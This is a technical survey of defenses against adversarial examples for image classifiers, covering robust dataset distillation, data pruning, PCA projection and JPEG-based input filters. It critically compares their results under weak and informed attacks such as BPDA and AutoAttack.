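$K_{xS}$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each training image, and $K_{SS}$ lists the training images' similarities to one another. Suppose there are only two training images, labelled $1$ and $-1$, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. Then $K_{SS}^{-1}Y_S$ gives them weights of 2 and $-2$. A new image with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to them scores $0.9\times2-0.6\times2=0.6$, so it is classified as $1$. Editing a training image changes the similarities and therefore the score, and a single derivative gives the rate of change.

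The kernel comes from a neural network with weights $\theta$:

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

Two images count as similar if the same small change to the weights moves the network's output in the same direction on both. In an infinitely wide network trained in small steps, this kernel stays constant during training, and kernel regression describes the trained network exactly. The procedure is then:

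1. Take a sample $S$ of training images, with equal numbers from each class. The experiments used between 5,000 and 40,000.
2. Draw a second sample $T$ from the training data to stand in for test images.
3. In the inner loop, run PGD on the images in $T$ against the kernel classifier built from $S$. This gives the attacked images $\tilde X_T$.
4. In the outer loop, compute the error on the attacked images,
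$$\big\|\,Y_T-K_{\tilde T S}\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,Y_S\,\big\|_2 ,$$
and move the images *and labels* in $S$ a small step in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until robust accuracy on a separate validation set stops rising.

For 40,000 images, $K_{SS}$ has 1.6 billion entries, and kernels for convolutional networks are especially slow to compute. Most of the experiments therefore used kernels for simple fully connected networks.

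Training on the optimised images instead of the originals raised a kernel classifier's robust accuracy on MNIST from 0.07% to 42.94%, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its clean accuracy fell from 98.46% to 97.67%. On CIFAR-10, the best kernel reached 60.14% clean accuracy and 36.30% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the optimised images and compared them with adversarially trained networks of the same design. The budgets in the table are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

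| Network | adv-KIP: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple CNN | 98.15% | 97.17% | 0.00% | 99.11% | 95.82% | 88.77% |
| CIFAR-10, simple CNN | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
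| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

The simple CNN's result of 67.03% was suspicious even before the AutoAttack evaluation, because it was more than twice the result after adversarial training and nearly twice that of the kernel for which the images were made. The high result came from the same overconfidence as with the robustified set. The network kept 66.33% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% when Auto-PGD used the loss that ignores the scale of the network's output scores.

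With adv-KIP, gradient masking begins while the images are still being optimised. Tsilivis and colleagues tracked the gradient of a kernel classifier during the optimisation and saw it shrink. The outer loop lowers the error on images attacked with PGD, and it can do so either by making the classifier robust or by weakening the gradient that PGD uses.

Changing the losses did not solve the problem. When Tsilivis and colleagues used the scale-free loss in the inner loop, the best network reached 2.11% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best result was 3.58% when the outer loop used TRADES, a loss that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. At a smaller $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, the original version of adv-KIP gave some robustness to VGG11, which reached 31.41% under AutoAttack, but ResNet20 reached only 0.69%.

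They also tested whether compression alone would remove fragile patterns. KIP, the method that adv-KIP extends, shrinks a dataset while preserving clean accuracy, without using adversarial attacks during optimisation. Kernel classifiers trained on KIP's images reached about 98% clean accuracy on MNIST, but 0.00% under a single-step gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the same attack was 2.50% with 1,000 KIP images and 0.10% with 10,000. Ordinary distillation therefore gives essentially no robustness at these budgets.

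### Optimising through one training step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, kept the neural network and simplified the training instead. Their method updates the network once on the edited images, attacks the *original* images with PGD, and then changes the edited images to lower the network's loss on the attacked ones. It traces the influence of the edited images $X$ only through the latest update, with learning rate $\gamma$:

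$$\theta(X)\approx\theta_{t-1}-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t-1},X).$$

On CIFAR-10, this gave 59.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. Wu and colleagues compare that with 48.20% for the robustified set of Ilyas and colleagues. The 48.20% matches a result measured with PGD, a weaker attack, so the comparison, if anything, understates the newer method's advantage.

This is good evidence that training data can give a network real robustness without a robust network to copy. But the perturbation budget is small, and Ilyas and colleagues reached 82.48% at the same budget with adversarial training, though they measured this under PGD. Building the training set also requires a PGD attack at every step.

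Wu and colleagues also proved that, in the toy problem with one strong coordinate and many weak ones, their objective leads to data on which standard training produces a robust linear classifier. The proof assumes a penalty on large weights, which leaves exactly one best classifier for each dataset, so the data can determine whether the classifier is robust. The proof does not apply to deep networks, which can fit the same images in many ways, some of them fragile.

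### Robust dataset distillation since 2025

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images per class. A survey, *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), called adversarial robustness a relatively underexplored part of the field. It describes a method, GUARD, that keeps the loss from curving sharply around each image with little extra computation. According to *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, the tests of GUARD used relatively weak attacks.

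The latter paper's own method, MAT, starts with adversarial training on the full dataset at 4/255 and records the network's weights along the way. It then adjusts the synthetic images so that a network trained on them in the standard way follows the same path. If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+M}$ are two recorded points, and $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ is where $N$ steps on the synthetic images lead from $\theta_t$, the method minimises

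$$\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta_{t+M}-\theta_t\|^2}.$$

During adversarial training, the weights change too abruptly for the synthetic images to reproduce their path. MAT therefore records a running average of the weights, which smooths the path. With ten images per class, accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 was 5.55% with an ordinary path, 4.80% with an adversarial path and 11.85% with a smoothed adversarial path.

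These figures are close to those of a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat", which has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy at any budget because no attack can change its answer. MAT's best AutoAttack result at 4/255 is 12.21%, with 35.96% clean accuracy. In the same test, its ordinary baseline scores 8.21% under AutoAttack and 6.48% under PGD. AutoAttack is the stronger attack and should give the lower figure, so small differences in these results mean little.

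Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, introduced a method called C²R, which concentrates on the images closest to being misclassified. It attacks each image and estimates the robust margin, the smallest lead that the correct class keeps over its closest rival under attack:

$$m(x)=\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\left[f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x+\delta)\right].$$

Images with a score $\max(0,\,1-m(x))$ above zero are misclassified or nearly misclassified, and C²R processes the images with the highest scores first. A second part of the loss pulls together the network's features for an image and its attacked version, and pushes away the features of other classes.

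Li, Ma and colleagues report that C²R improves robust accuracy by 2.8% on average, but their AutoAttack results are less encouraging. The table compares C²R on CIFAR-10 with ROME, a 2025 method that uses a robust network to guide distillation, and D⁴M, which generates representative images with a diffusion model and has no robustness objective.

| Images per class | Method | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
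|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | D⁴M | 48.16% | 20.14% | 18.51% | 5.07% |
| 10 | ROME | 47.94% | 24.01% | 16.10% | 2.03% |
| 10 | C²R | 48.31% | 29.12% | 18.95% | 2.31% |
| 50 | D⁴M | 69.81% | 23.08% | 21.77% | 3.50% |
| 50 | ROME | 60.21% | 20.90% | 18.99% | 3.10% |
| 50 | C²R | 64.73% | 27.04% | 22.49% | 3.56% |

With ten images per class, C²R beats D⁴M by nine points under PGD but by less than half a point under AutoAttack, and it is less robust than D⁴M at 4/255. With fifty images per class, the two are almost equally robust, and D⁴M's clean accuracy is five points higher. At these dataset sizes, most of the apparent gain from aiming for robustness disappears under a stronger attack.

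The PGD results also show a sign of gradient masking. For four of the five set sizes tested on CIFAR-10, a single gradient step at 2/255 fooled C²R's network more often than PGD did. C²R clearly leads with one image per class, scoring 13.36% under AutoAttack at 4/255, against 1.93% for D⁴M. But its clean accuracy is only 35.04%, and 13.36% is again close to the score for labelling every image "cat". At 8/255, C²R's accuracy is between 0.88% and 4.17% even under PGD.

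### Discarding outlying images

A cheaper idea is to delete training images instead of rewriting them. An ambiguous image may force a network to use some fragile pattern to fit its label, much as the wrong labels did in Nakkiran's example of nearly black and nearly white images. Liu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Less is More*, tried two ways of finding such images:

- For MNIST, they trained a network on digits from 340 computer fonts, rotated and scaled to give 71,400 images. They then discarded every handwritten digit to which this network gave too low a probability of the correct class. At a threshold of 0.9999, 30,618 of the 60,000 images remained.
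- For data without such clean models, they trained a network on the whole set and discarded the images on which it was least confident. A threshold of 0.9999999 left 24,678 MNIST images.

They attacked the networks with an iterative gradient method similar to PGD. After five iterations, accuracy was 82.8% with the font-based set and above 92.6% with the other. Clean accuracy on MNIST stayed above 95%. On SVHN house numbers, it fell from 94.26% to 89.41% as the set shrank from 40,556 images to 28,420.

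Five attack iterations are a weak test, and the classifier failed when the attack ran for longer. Liu and colleagues combined the pruned network with a detector that rejects an image if the pruned and unpruned networks' outputs differ too much. After fifteen iterations, the detector caught 96.31% of the attacked images, but the classifier correctly labelled only 1.71% of the rest. The defence's overall success rate of 96.37% therefore came almost entirely from the detector.

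Liu and colleagues used an attack that did not take the detector into account, and left attackers who know about the detector to future work. Both networks are differentiable, so such an attacker could add the difference between their outputs to the PGD loss and look for images that fool the classifier while keeping the two outputs close. The results do not establish that pruning makes a network robust.

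### Flattening the data onto its principal components

Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much the data vary along them. On CIFAR-10, the first 300 of the 3,072 directions account for 96.85% of the variation. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, measured how much of a standard network's gradient $g$ lies in the first $d$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_d$:

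$$\alpha_d(g)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(g^{\top}v_i)^2}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

For a standard DenseNet, the first 300 directions contained only 4.0% of the gradient. The network was most sensitive to changes that hardly occur in the images, and an attacker can exploit this with small perturbations. The proposed remedy edits the training images and leaves test images alone:

1. Compute the mean training image $\bar x$, the directions $v_i$ and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each.
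2. Keep the part of each image that lies in the first $d$ directions.
3. In the next ten directions, add random noise with ten times the natural standard deviation, and leave the rest at zero.

If $a_i$ is the image's coordinate in direction $v_i$ and each $\xi_i$ is a standard normal random number, the edited image is

$$x'=\bar x+\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i v_i+\sum_{i=d+1}^{d+10}10\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\xi_i\,v_i .$$

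Projection removes the small-scale patterns that predict the label, but it does not stop a network from responding to those directions, since its random initial weights already do. Adding noise along those directions penalises that response, because it now causes errors during training.

The results are for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the prediction. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

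| Training images | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbation needed | Gradient in first 300 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.08% | 0.090 | 4.0% |
| First 800 directions | 93.03% | 0.160 | 24.4% |
| First 800, plus noise | 91.18% | 0.208 | 46.0% |
| First 300 directions | 88.29% | 0.256 | 71.3% |
| First 300, plus noise | 83.47% | 0.308 | 94.2% |
| Original, with TRADES | 78.78% | 0.664 | 41.6% |

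Projecting onto the first 800 directions and adding noise more than doubles the perturbation an attacker needs, but lowers clean accuracy by about three points. TRADES more than triples that figure, although slightly less of its gradient lies in the first 300 directions. The gradient's direction therefore explains only part of robustness. Even with the strongest version of the projection, the median perturbation needed was 0.265, so an attacker with the common $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 would fool the classifier on most images.

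Li, Cheng and colleagues also combined the projection, without noise, with a training loss called MMC. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 43.9% under ten steps of PGD and 29.2% under fifty. The MMC loss without projection gave 25.6% and 9.2%, so the projection appears to help. An adversarially trained network dropped much less with the extra steps, from 50.5% to 48.9%. The projected network's accuracy might well have fallen further with more steps, and the experiments did not include AutoAttack, so 29.2% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

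### Mixing robustified images into each batch

Training only on robustified images lowers clean accuracy by about ten percentage points. Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, tried to recover some of that accuracy by mixing the published CIFAR-10 robustified set with the original images. They drew a fixed share $\alpha$ of every training batch from the robustified set and trained a ResNet-50 at each value of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

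Clean accuracy was only about four points lower with 90% robustified images than with none. Robust accuracy rose with the share of robustified images, and even 10% brought a large gain. The attacks were 100 steps of PGD at $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, and seven steps at $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The robustified images gave little protection at 8/255. Wang and Horne say the results fell short of the best defenses of the time.

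The definition of a useful feature explains both the benefit and the limit. In a mixed training set, the usefulness of a feature $f$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\,U_{\mathcal{D}}(f)+\alpha\,U_{\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R}(f).$$

If a non-robust feature is useless in the robustified set, a mix with 90% robustified data reduces the feature's usefulness to a tenth of its original value. The model can still lower its training loss by using the feature, which helps clean accuracy but leaves the model vulnerable to attack. Since robust accuracy rose with the share of robustified data, mixing is a compromise between the two datasets rather than an improvement on the robustified set.

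The protection also did not extend to other kinds of change. When an attacker could choose the worst rotation of up to 30 degrees, a ResNet-50 trained on the original images was 36.77% accurate, compared with 24.94% for one trained only on robustified images.

### What to check first

Anyone choosing among these methods should first look for an AutoAttack result at the perturbation budget they care about. If there is none, they can train a network on the edited data and run AutoAttack themselves. Running only Auto-PGD with the scale-free loss is quicker, and it was enough to reduce the accuracy of adv-KIP's simple CNN to zero. The test should use the architecture and training recipe they intend to use in deployment, because adv-KIP's accuracy at a small budget ranged from under 1% to over 31% depending on the network.

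The result should then be compared with always guessing the same class, with standard training on an ordinary dataset of the same size, and with adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest AutoAttack accuracy reported for any of these methods is adv-KIP's 3.58%, which is below the 10% from always guessing the same class. Wu and colleagues' method reaches 59.52% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, so it is the one to try first if that budget is enough.

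## Compressing the input: standard filters and feature distillation

Compression is a natural input filter because it discards details too faint for people to notice, and an adversarial perturbation consists of such details. Several compression filters from 2017 and 2018 stopped many attacks designed without regard to them, but attackers who took the filter into account usually got past it.

### What four standard filters discard

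Guo and colleagues tried four filters of this kind on ImageNet photographs:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of eight levels. It discards any difference too small to move a value to another level.
- JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100, describes each small block of the image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. It discards mostly fine, faint texture.
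- Total variation minimisation drops half of the pixels at random and builds the simplest image that roughly agrees with the other half. It discards small fluctuations between neighbouring pixels.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5×5-pixel patches of clean photographs. It discards anything that the patches cannot reproduce.

For total variation minimisation, let the mask $M$ be 1 at the pixels the filter keeps and 0 at the others. The filter replaces the image $x$ with the image $z$ that solves

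$$\min_z\;\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The first term keeps $z$ close to the remaining pixels. The second, weighted by $\lambda=0.03$, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. In a strip one pixel high with values 100, 104, 98 and 103, the total variation is $4+6+5=15$, and flattening the strip to a single value reduces it to zero. A rise from 50 to 150 counts as 100 whether it happens in one pixel or over ten, so the filter can keep sharp outlines while smoothing away texture.

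Quilting rebuilds the image from a database of a million patches taken from the ImageNet training set. For each part of the image, it finds the most similar patches, picks the best match or one of the ten best at random, and joins neighbouring patches where the seam shows least. The classifier receives none of the pixels the attacker changed, but those pixels still determine which patches the filter picks, and this was enough for attacks to fool the classifier.

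### Attackers who ignore the filter

Guo and colleagues measured a perturbation by its $\ell_2$ norm relative to the image's, $\|x'-x\|_2/\|x\|_2$. They first attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on clean images, and added the filter only when classifying the attacked images. Total variation minimisation and quilting brought accuracy back to 30–40%. Quilting worked about equally well against weak and strong attacks, but it greatly reduced accuracy on clean images because the network had not been trained on quilted images.

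Retraining the network on filtered images helped. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy against perturbations of average size 0.06 when the attacker has their weights but doesn't know about the filter. The last column is for a 2017 form of adversarial training that used single-step attacks computed against other networks.

| Attack | Total variation | Quilting | Adversarial training, 2017 |
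|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.29% | 69.66% | 80.3% |
| One gradient step | 31.37% | 39.55% | 69.15% |
| Ten gradient steps | 40.99% | 33.22% | 5.07% |
| DeepFool | 44.69% | 34.54% | 1.84% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 48.41% | 30.51% | 22.23% |

DeepFool repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest class boundary. Both filters beat adversarial training of that period against every attack tested except the single-gradient-step attack used in that training. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak defenses even in this test.

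With total variation minimisation, a one-step gradient attack did more damage than a ten-step attack. The attacker computed gradients through the network but not the filter, and the ten-step attack probably fitted its perturbation so closely to the network alone that the filter disrupted it more. In a test of the whole pipeline, the same result would be a sign of gradient masking.

The filters looked even better when the attacker could develop attacks only on an ordinary network. In that setting, quilting with a retrained network withstood 80–90% of attacks, even with perturbations of nearly 0.08. Combining cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting with a different architecture gave 70–72% accuracy under all four attacks, compared with 75.1% on clean images.

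### Attackers who account for the filter

Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and quilting to resist an informed attacker too, because both are random and hard to differentiate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested this in 2018. The attacks used BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, computing the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. They added EOT against total variation minimisation and quilting to average out the randomness.

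The test used perturbations of size 0.01, one-sixth of those in the table above. At that size, the best filters had kept more than 60% accuracy against attacks not designed to account for them. The new attacks reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0%. They also made the network choose a particular wrong class every time, which is harder than causing any error.

The paper's text puts this perturbation at a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel, but its results table gives 0.005. Only the smaller figure is possible, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of an image's root-mean-square value is therefore at most 0.01. So the attacks changed a typical colour value by about one level out of 255.

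Quilting fails for much the same reason as rounding. Each part of the image is closest to some patch in the database, and a small change that moves it past the midpoint between two patches swaps one for the other. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes that the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know the exact quilting process.

### JPEG retested in 2025

Newer architectures have not made JPEG a better defense. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used it as a baseline for their defense, a set of random learned filters, and attacked ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 4/255. The first two networks in the table are convolutional and the other two are vision transformers. The figures are for JPEG at quality 50, and the clean accuracies in the informed test also match that setting.

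| Network | Clean | PGD, filter ignored | AutoAttack, filter ignored | PGD or AutoAttack with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 44.97% | 41.27% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.72% | 37.57% | 7.64% | 0% |
| DeiT-S | 80.95% | 19.05% | 28.57% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.07% | 35.45% | 38.10% | 0% |

JPEG gave partial protection against attacks that ignored the compression but none against attacks that accounted for it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/189, so the test probably used only about 189 images. The middle columns are therefore imprecise, but getting none of 189 images right still puts the true accuracy under the attack that accounted for JPEG below about 2%.

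### Why ordinary JPEG is a poor filter

*Feature Distillation*, from 2018, attributes JPEG's weakness as a defense to its design for human viewers. People notice coarse shading more than fine texture, so JPEG rounds high frequencies more heavily than low ones. The researchers found that perturbations from a single gradient step are spread almost evenly over all frequencies, so JPEG leaves much of their low-frequency part in place. It also destroys high-frequency detail that a classifier may use.

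In a test with MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 reduced clean accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the attack still succeeded 62% of the time. Feature distillation still uses JPEG but changes the rule for how coarsely to round each frequency.

### The block cosine transform

JPEG cuts each colour channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It compares each block with 64 fixed patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard-like texture, and records how much of each pattern the block contains. For pixel values $x_{kl}$, the coefficient of pattern $(i,j)$ is

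$$C_{ij}=\sum_{k=0}^{7}\sum_{l=0}^{7}x_{kl}\,b^{ij}_{kl},\qquad b^{ij}_{kl}=\frac{a_i a_j}{4}\cos\frac{(2k+1)i\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2l+1)j\pi}{16},$$

where $a_0=1/\sqrt2$ and every other $a_i$ is 1. In the uniform pattern, $b^{00}$, all 64 entries equal $1/8$, so its coefficient is eight times the block's average brightness. Adding up all the patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient, gives back the original block.

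The transform itself loses nothing. JPEG saves space by *quantising* the coefficients, which means rounding each one to a multiple of a step $q$:

$$Q(C)=q\cdot\mathrm{round}(C/q).$$

A larger step discards more. With $q=30$, every coefficient between $-15$ and $15$ becomes zero and its pattern disappears from the block.

### The 16-epsilon rule

Because the transform is a weighted sum, the coefficients of an attacked block are those of the clean block plus those of the perturbation. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, a coefficient of the perturbation satisfies

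$$|C_\delta|\le\epsilon\sum_{k,l}|b_{kl}|\le 8\epsilon .$$

The second inequality holds because the squares of a pattern's 64 entries add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at most $\sqrt{64}=8$. The uniform pattern reaches this limit. For the other patterns, the true maximum lies between about $6.6\epsilon$ and $8\epsilon$, so the bound is close for every pattern.

However, the attacker cannot push every coefficient to $8\epsilon$ at once. The squares of the perturbation's 64 coefficients have the same sum as the squares of its 64 pixel changes, which is at most $64\epsilon^2$. The root-mean-square coefficient is therefore at most $\epsilon$, and one coefficient can reach $8\epsilon$ only if all the others are zero. At a budget of 8/255, a typical coefficient is no larger than 8, although a single one could reach 64. This helps explain why modest quantization steps can disrupt a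 perturbation not designed to survive them.

Rounding turns the perturbation's coefficient into zero if it is smaller than half a step. To guarantee this for every coefficient, the step must satisfy

$$\frac{q}{2}>8\epsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>16\epsilon .$$

| Budget | Largest possible coefficient | Step required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (1.3/255) | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 0.008 (2/255) | 16.3 | 32.6 |
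| 4/255 | 32 | 64 |
| 8/255 | 64 | 128 |

*Feature Distillation* tests the rule against single-step attacks with five budgets from 0.005 to 0.015. The predicted quantization steps, which range from 20.5 to 61.4, closely match those at which measured accuracy on attacked images reached 100%.

At the budgets that robustness tests normally use, the rule also removes natural image detail. With a step of 128, the filter erases every pattern whose coefficient is below 64. For a pattern with entries of $1/8$ and $-1/8$, this includes any natural texture that varies by less than 8 levels either side of the average. The filter cannot distinguish the attacker's faint texture from that of fur or grass, so a step large enough to remove one also removes the other.

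### How rounding helps an informed attacker

In practice, the filter rounds the *sum* of the image's coefficient and the perturbation's. The result can be very different from that of the rule, which applies to a perturbation rounded separately.

With a quantization step of 30, the filter rounds a clean coefficient of 14 to 0, because $14/30$ is about 0.47. If the attacker raises the coefficient by 2, to 16, the ratio becomes about 0.53 and the filter outputs 30 instead of 0.

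The attacker can do this with a small perturbation. For a pattern with entries of $1/8$ and $-1/8$, changing 16 of the block's 64 pixels by one level moves the coefficient by $16\times\frac18=2$. When the filter rebuilds the block, the extra 30 shifts all 64 pixels by $30/8=3.75$ levels. The perturbation had an $\ell_2$ norm of 4 before the filter, and this shift alone has a norm of 30.

An attacker who ignores the filter crosses a rounding threshold only by accident, and the resulting jump may push the network towards the right answer as easily as the wrong one. An attacker who knows about the filter looks for coefficients close to a threshold, such as 15 or 45, and pushes them across it when the jump would harm the classification.

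BPDA automates the search. Rounding is the main part of JPEG that blocks gradients, and the inverse transform exactly undoes the transform. Ignoring the rounding is therefore equivalent to ignoring the whole filter, which is the shortcut that *Obfuscated Gradients* used. An attacker can also make JPEG differentiable by replacing the rounding with a smooth staircase. The staircase is steepest near the midpoints between rounded values, so its gradient gives more weight to the coefficients that are easiest to push to a different rounded value.

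### One pass or two

Feature distillation has two versions. The one-pass version decompresses an ordinary JPEG file, rounds the coefficients again with the new steps, and rebuilds the image for the classifier. The rounding problem applies in full to this version because the clean coefficients can lie anywhere, including just below a midpoint.

The two-pass version also uses the new steps earlier, when the camera first compresses the image. Every clean coefficient is then already a multiple of the step. Suppose the first pass has turned a coefficient of 16 into 30. If the attacker moves it to any value between 15 and 45, the second pass returns it to 30 and the perturbation vanishes completely:

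$$Q\big(Q(C)+C_\delta\big)=Q(C)\qquad\text{whenever }|C_\delta|<\frac q2 .$$

With two passes, the 16-epsilon rule becomes a guarantee, apart from small rounding errors when software stores pixels as whole numbers. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the filter, because no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's input.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker acts between the two passes, for example by altering a stored file or intercepting it on its way to the classifier. A sticker on a road sign is already in the picture before the first pass, when the coefficients are not yet multiples of the step. The first pass can then amplify the change, and the second has no effect because the coefficients are already multiples, so two passes are no better than one. The operator must also control the camera, which rules out a service that classifies pictures its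 users upload.

Above the limit set by the rule, the protection weakens quickly. With a step of 30, an attacker who changes all 64 pixels by 2 levels can move a suitable coefficient from 30 to 46. The second pass then rounds it to 60, so the filter nearly doubles the change, from 16 to 30, instead of removing it.

### Choosing the steps

Large steps also damage clean images, so the final design uses two step sizes:

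1. Split clean images into 8×8 blocks and compute the coefficients.
2. For each of the 64 frequencies, measure how much the coefficient varies from block to block, as a standard deviation.
3. Use a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most, and a step of 30 for the other 49.

Under this rule, a step of 30 covers budgets up to 1.9/255, and a step of 20 covers only 1.25/255. Even with two passes, the guarantee therefore extends only to changes of one level per pixel, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Both steps are also smaller than the 32.6 required at 0.008, the perturbation size used to choose them.

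The reason given for protecting the frequencies that vary most is that a pattern present in large amounts contributes more to the network's output. I don't find this convincing. The damage from a rounding error depends on how strongly the output $F$ responds to a change in the coefficient,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial C_{ij}}=\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{kl}}\,b^{ij}_{kl},$$

and the size of the coefficient does not appear in this formula. Li, Cheng and colleagues found that a standard network's gradient lay almost entirely in directions along which the images hardly vary. The better argument for the design is experimental: with 15 finely rounded frequencies, the filter cost about one point of clean accuracy.

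### Reported results by threat model

In the main test, the attackers had MobileNet's weights but ignored the filter. The researchers measured clean accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, then used six attacks to perturb the first 100 that the network classified correctly.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Average over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 3.5% |
| Bit-depth reduction, 5 bits | 69.4% | 21.8% |
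| JPEG, quality 90 | 69.0% | 21.3% |
| Quilting | 63.5% | 50.5% |
| Total variation minimisation | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Feature distillation, one pass | 68.5% | 56% |
| Feature distillation, two passes | 68.5% | 91% |

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG might have scored higher with harsher settings, but the test used settings that lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. One pass did slightly worse than total variation minimisation on attacked images but much better on clean ones. It took 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 39 for total variation minimisation and 32 for quilting.

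The accuracies behind the one-pass average varied widely. Accuracy was 86% under Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack, whose minimal perturbations leave little for the filter to remove, but 13% under a single gradient step. Two passes did much better against most attacks, except one that changes as few pixels as possible with no limit on the size of each change, which can produce coefficients too large for these steps. With only 100 pictures, a score of 91% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84% to 95%.

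In a black-box test, the researchers trained the classifier on filtered images. The attacker used a network trained on the original images and never queried the defended system. Accuracy averaged 81% with one pass and 99% with two.

The test against informed attackers used 100 iterations of BPDA on a different network, Inception-v3, and covered only the one-pass version. Multiplying all the quantization steps by two or three made the filter coarser.

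| Filter | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 77% | 0% |
| Quilting | 72% | 0% |
| Total variation minimisation | 68% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature distillation, normal steps | 77% | 10% |
| Feature distillation, double steps | 76% | 42% |
| Feature distillation, triple steps | 74% | 60% |

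The paper's abstract reports about 60% accuracy under this attack and a loss of about 1% on clean images, but these figures come from different filters. The filter with 60% accuracy under attack lost four points on clean images, while the one that lost one point had only 10% accuracy under attack.

The redesigned steps do balance clean accuracy and robustness better than ordinary JPEG, which lost 17 points of clean accuracy to keep 45% accuracy under attack. But the 60% figure has no stated perturbation budget, so it can't be compared with adversarial training results. Coarser rounding also slows BPDA, because the filtered image doesn't change until a coefficient crosses a midpoint, so an attack that stops after 100 iterations may stop too soon.

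### The white-box retest

In *Countering Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Gao (2021) ran BPDA for 1,000 iterations instead of 100, and feature distillation kept only 2% accuracy. They also used a newer network, Inception-v4, so the extra iterations may not be the only cause. A gentler filter probably doesn't explain the result, because feature distillation lowered clean accuracy by five points in their test, more than the triple-step version did in the original.

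They also compared the filters on ResNet-v2-50 using attacks that did not account for the filtering. The third column below gives results for an iterative gradient attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Filter | ResNet, clean | ResNet, filter ignored | Inception-v4, clean | Inception-v4, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 9.5% | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 60.5% | 50.0% | 74% | 1% |
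| Total variation minimisation | 58.2% | 48.8% | 74% | 0% |
| Feature distillation | 59.5% | 53.3% | 73% | 2% |

In this comparison, feature distillation is barely better than ordinary JPEG even when the attacker ignores it, and it loses slightly more clean accuracy. Under a single gradient step at 8/255, feature distillation kept 21.4% and JPEG 21.1%. The large lead in the original paper came partly from comparing it with JPEG at quality 90, which compresses images much less.

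Zhang and Gao proposed their own redesign of JPEG. JPEG normally converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, but they found that skipping this conversion preserved more clean accuracy. They ranked frequencies by the size of the perturbation's coefficients relative to the image's, and used a step of 16 where the image dominates and 50 elsewhere. By the 16-epsilon rule, a step of 16 corresponds to a budget of 1/255. They also trained several versions of the network on noisy images compressed to different degrees, and averaged the predictions of five of them.

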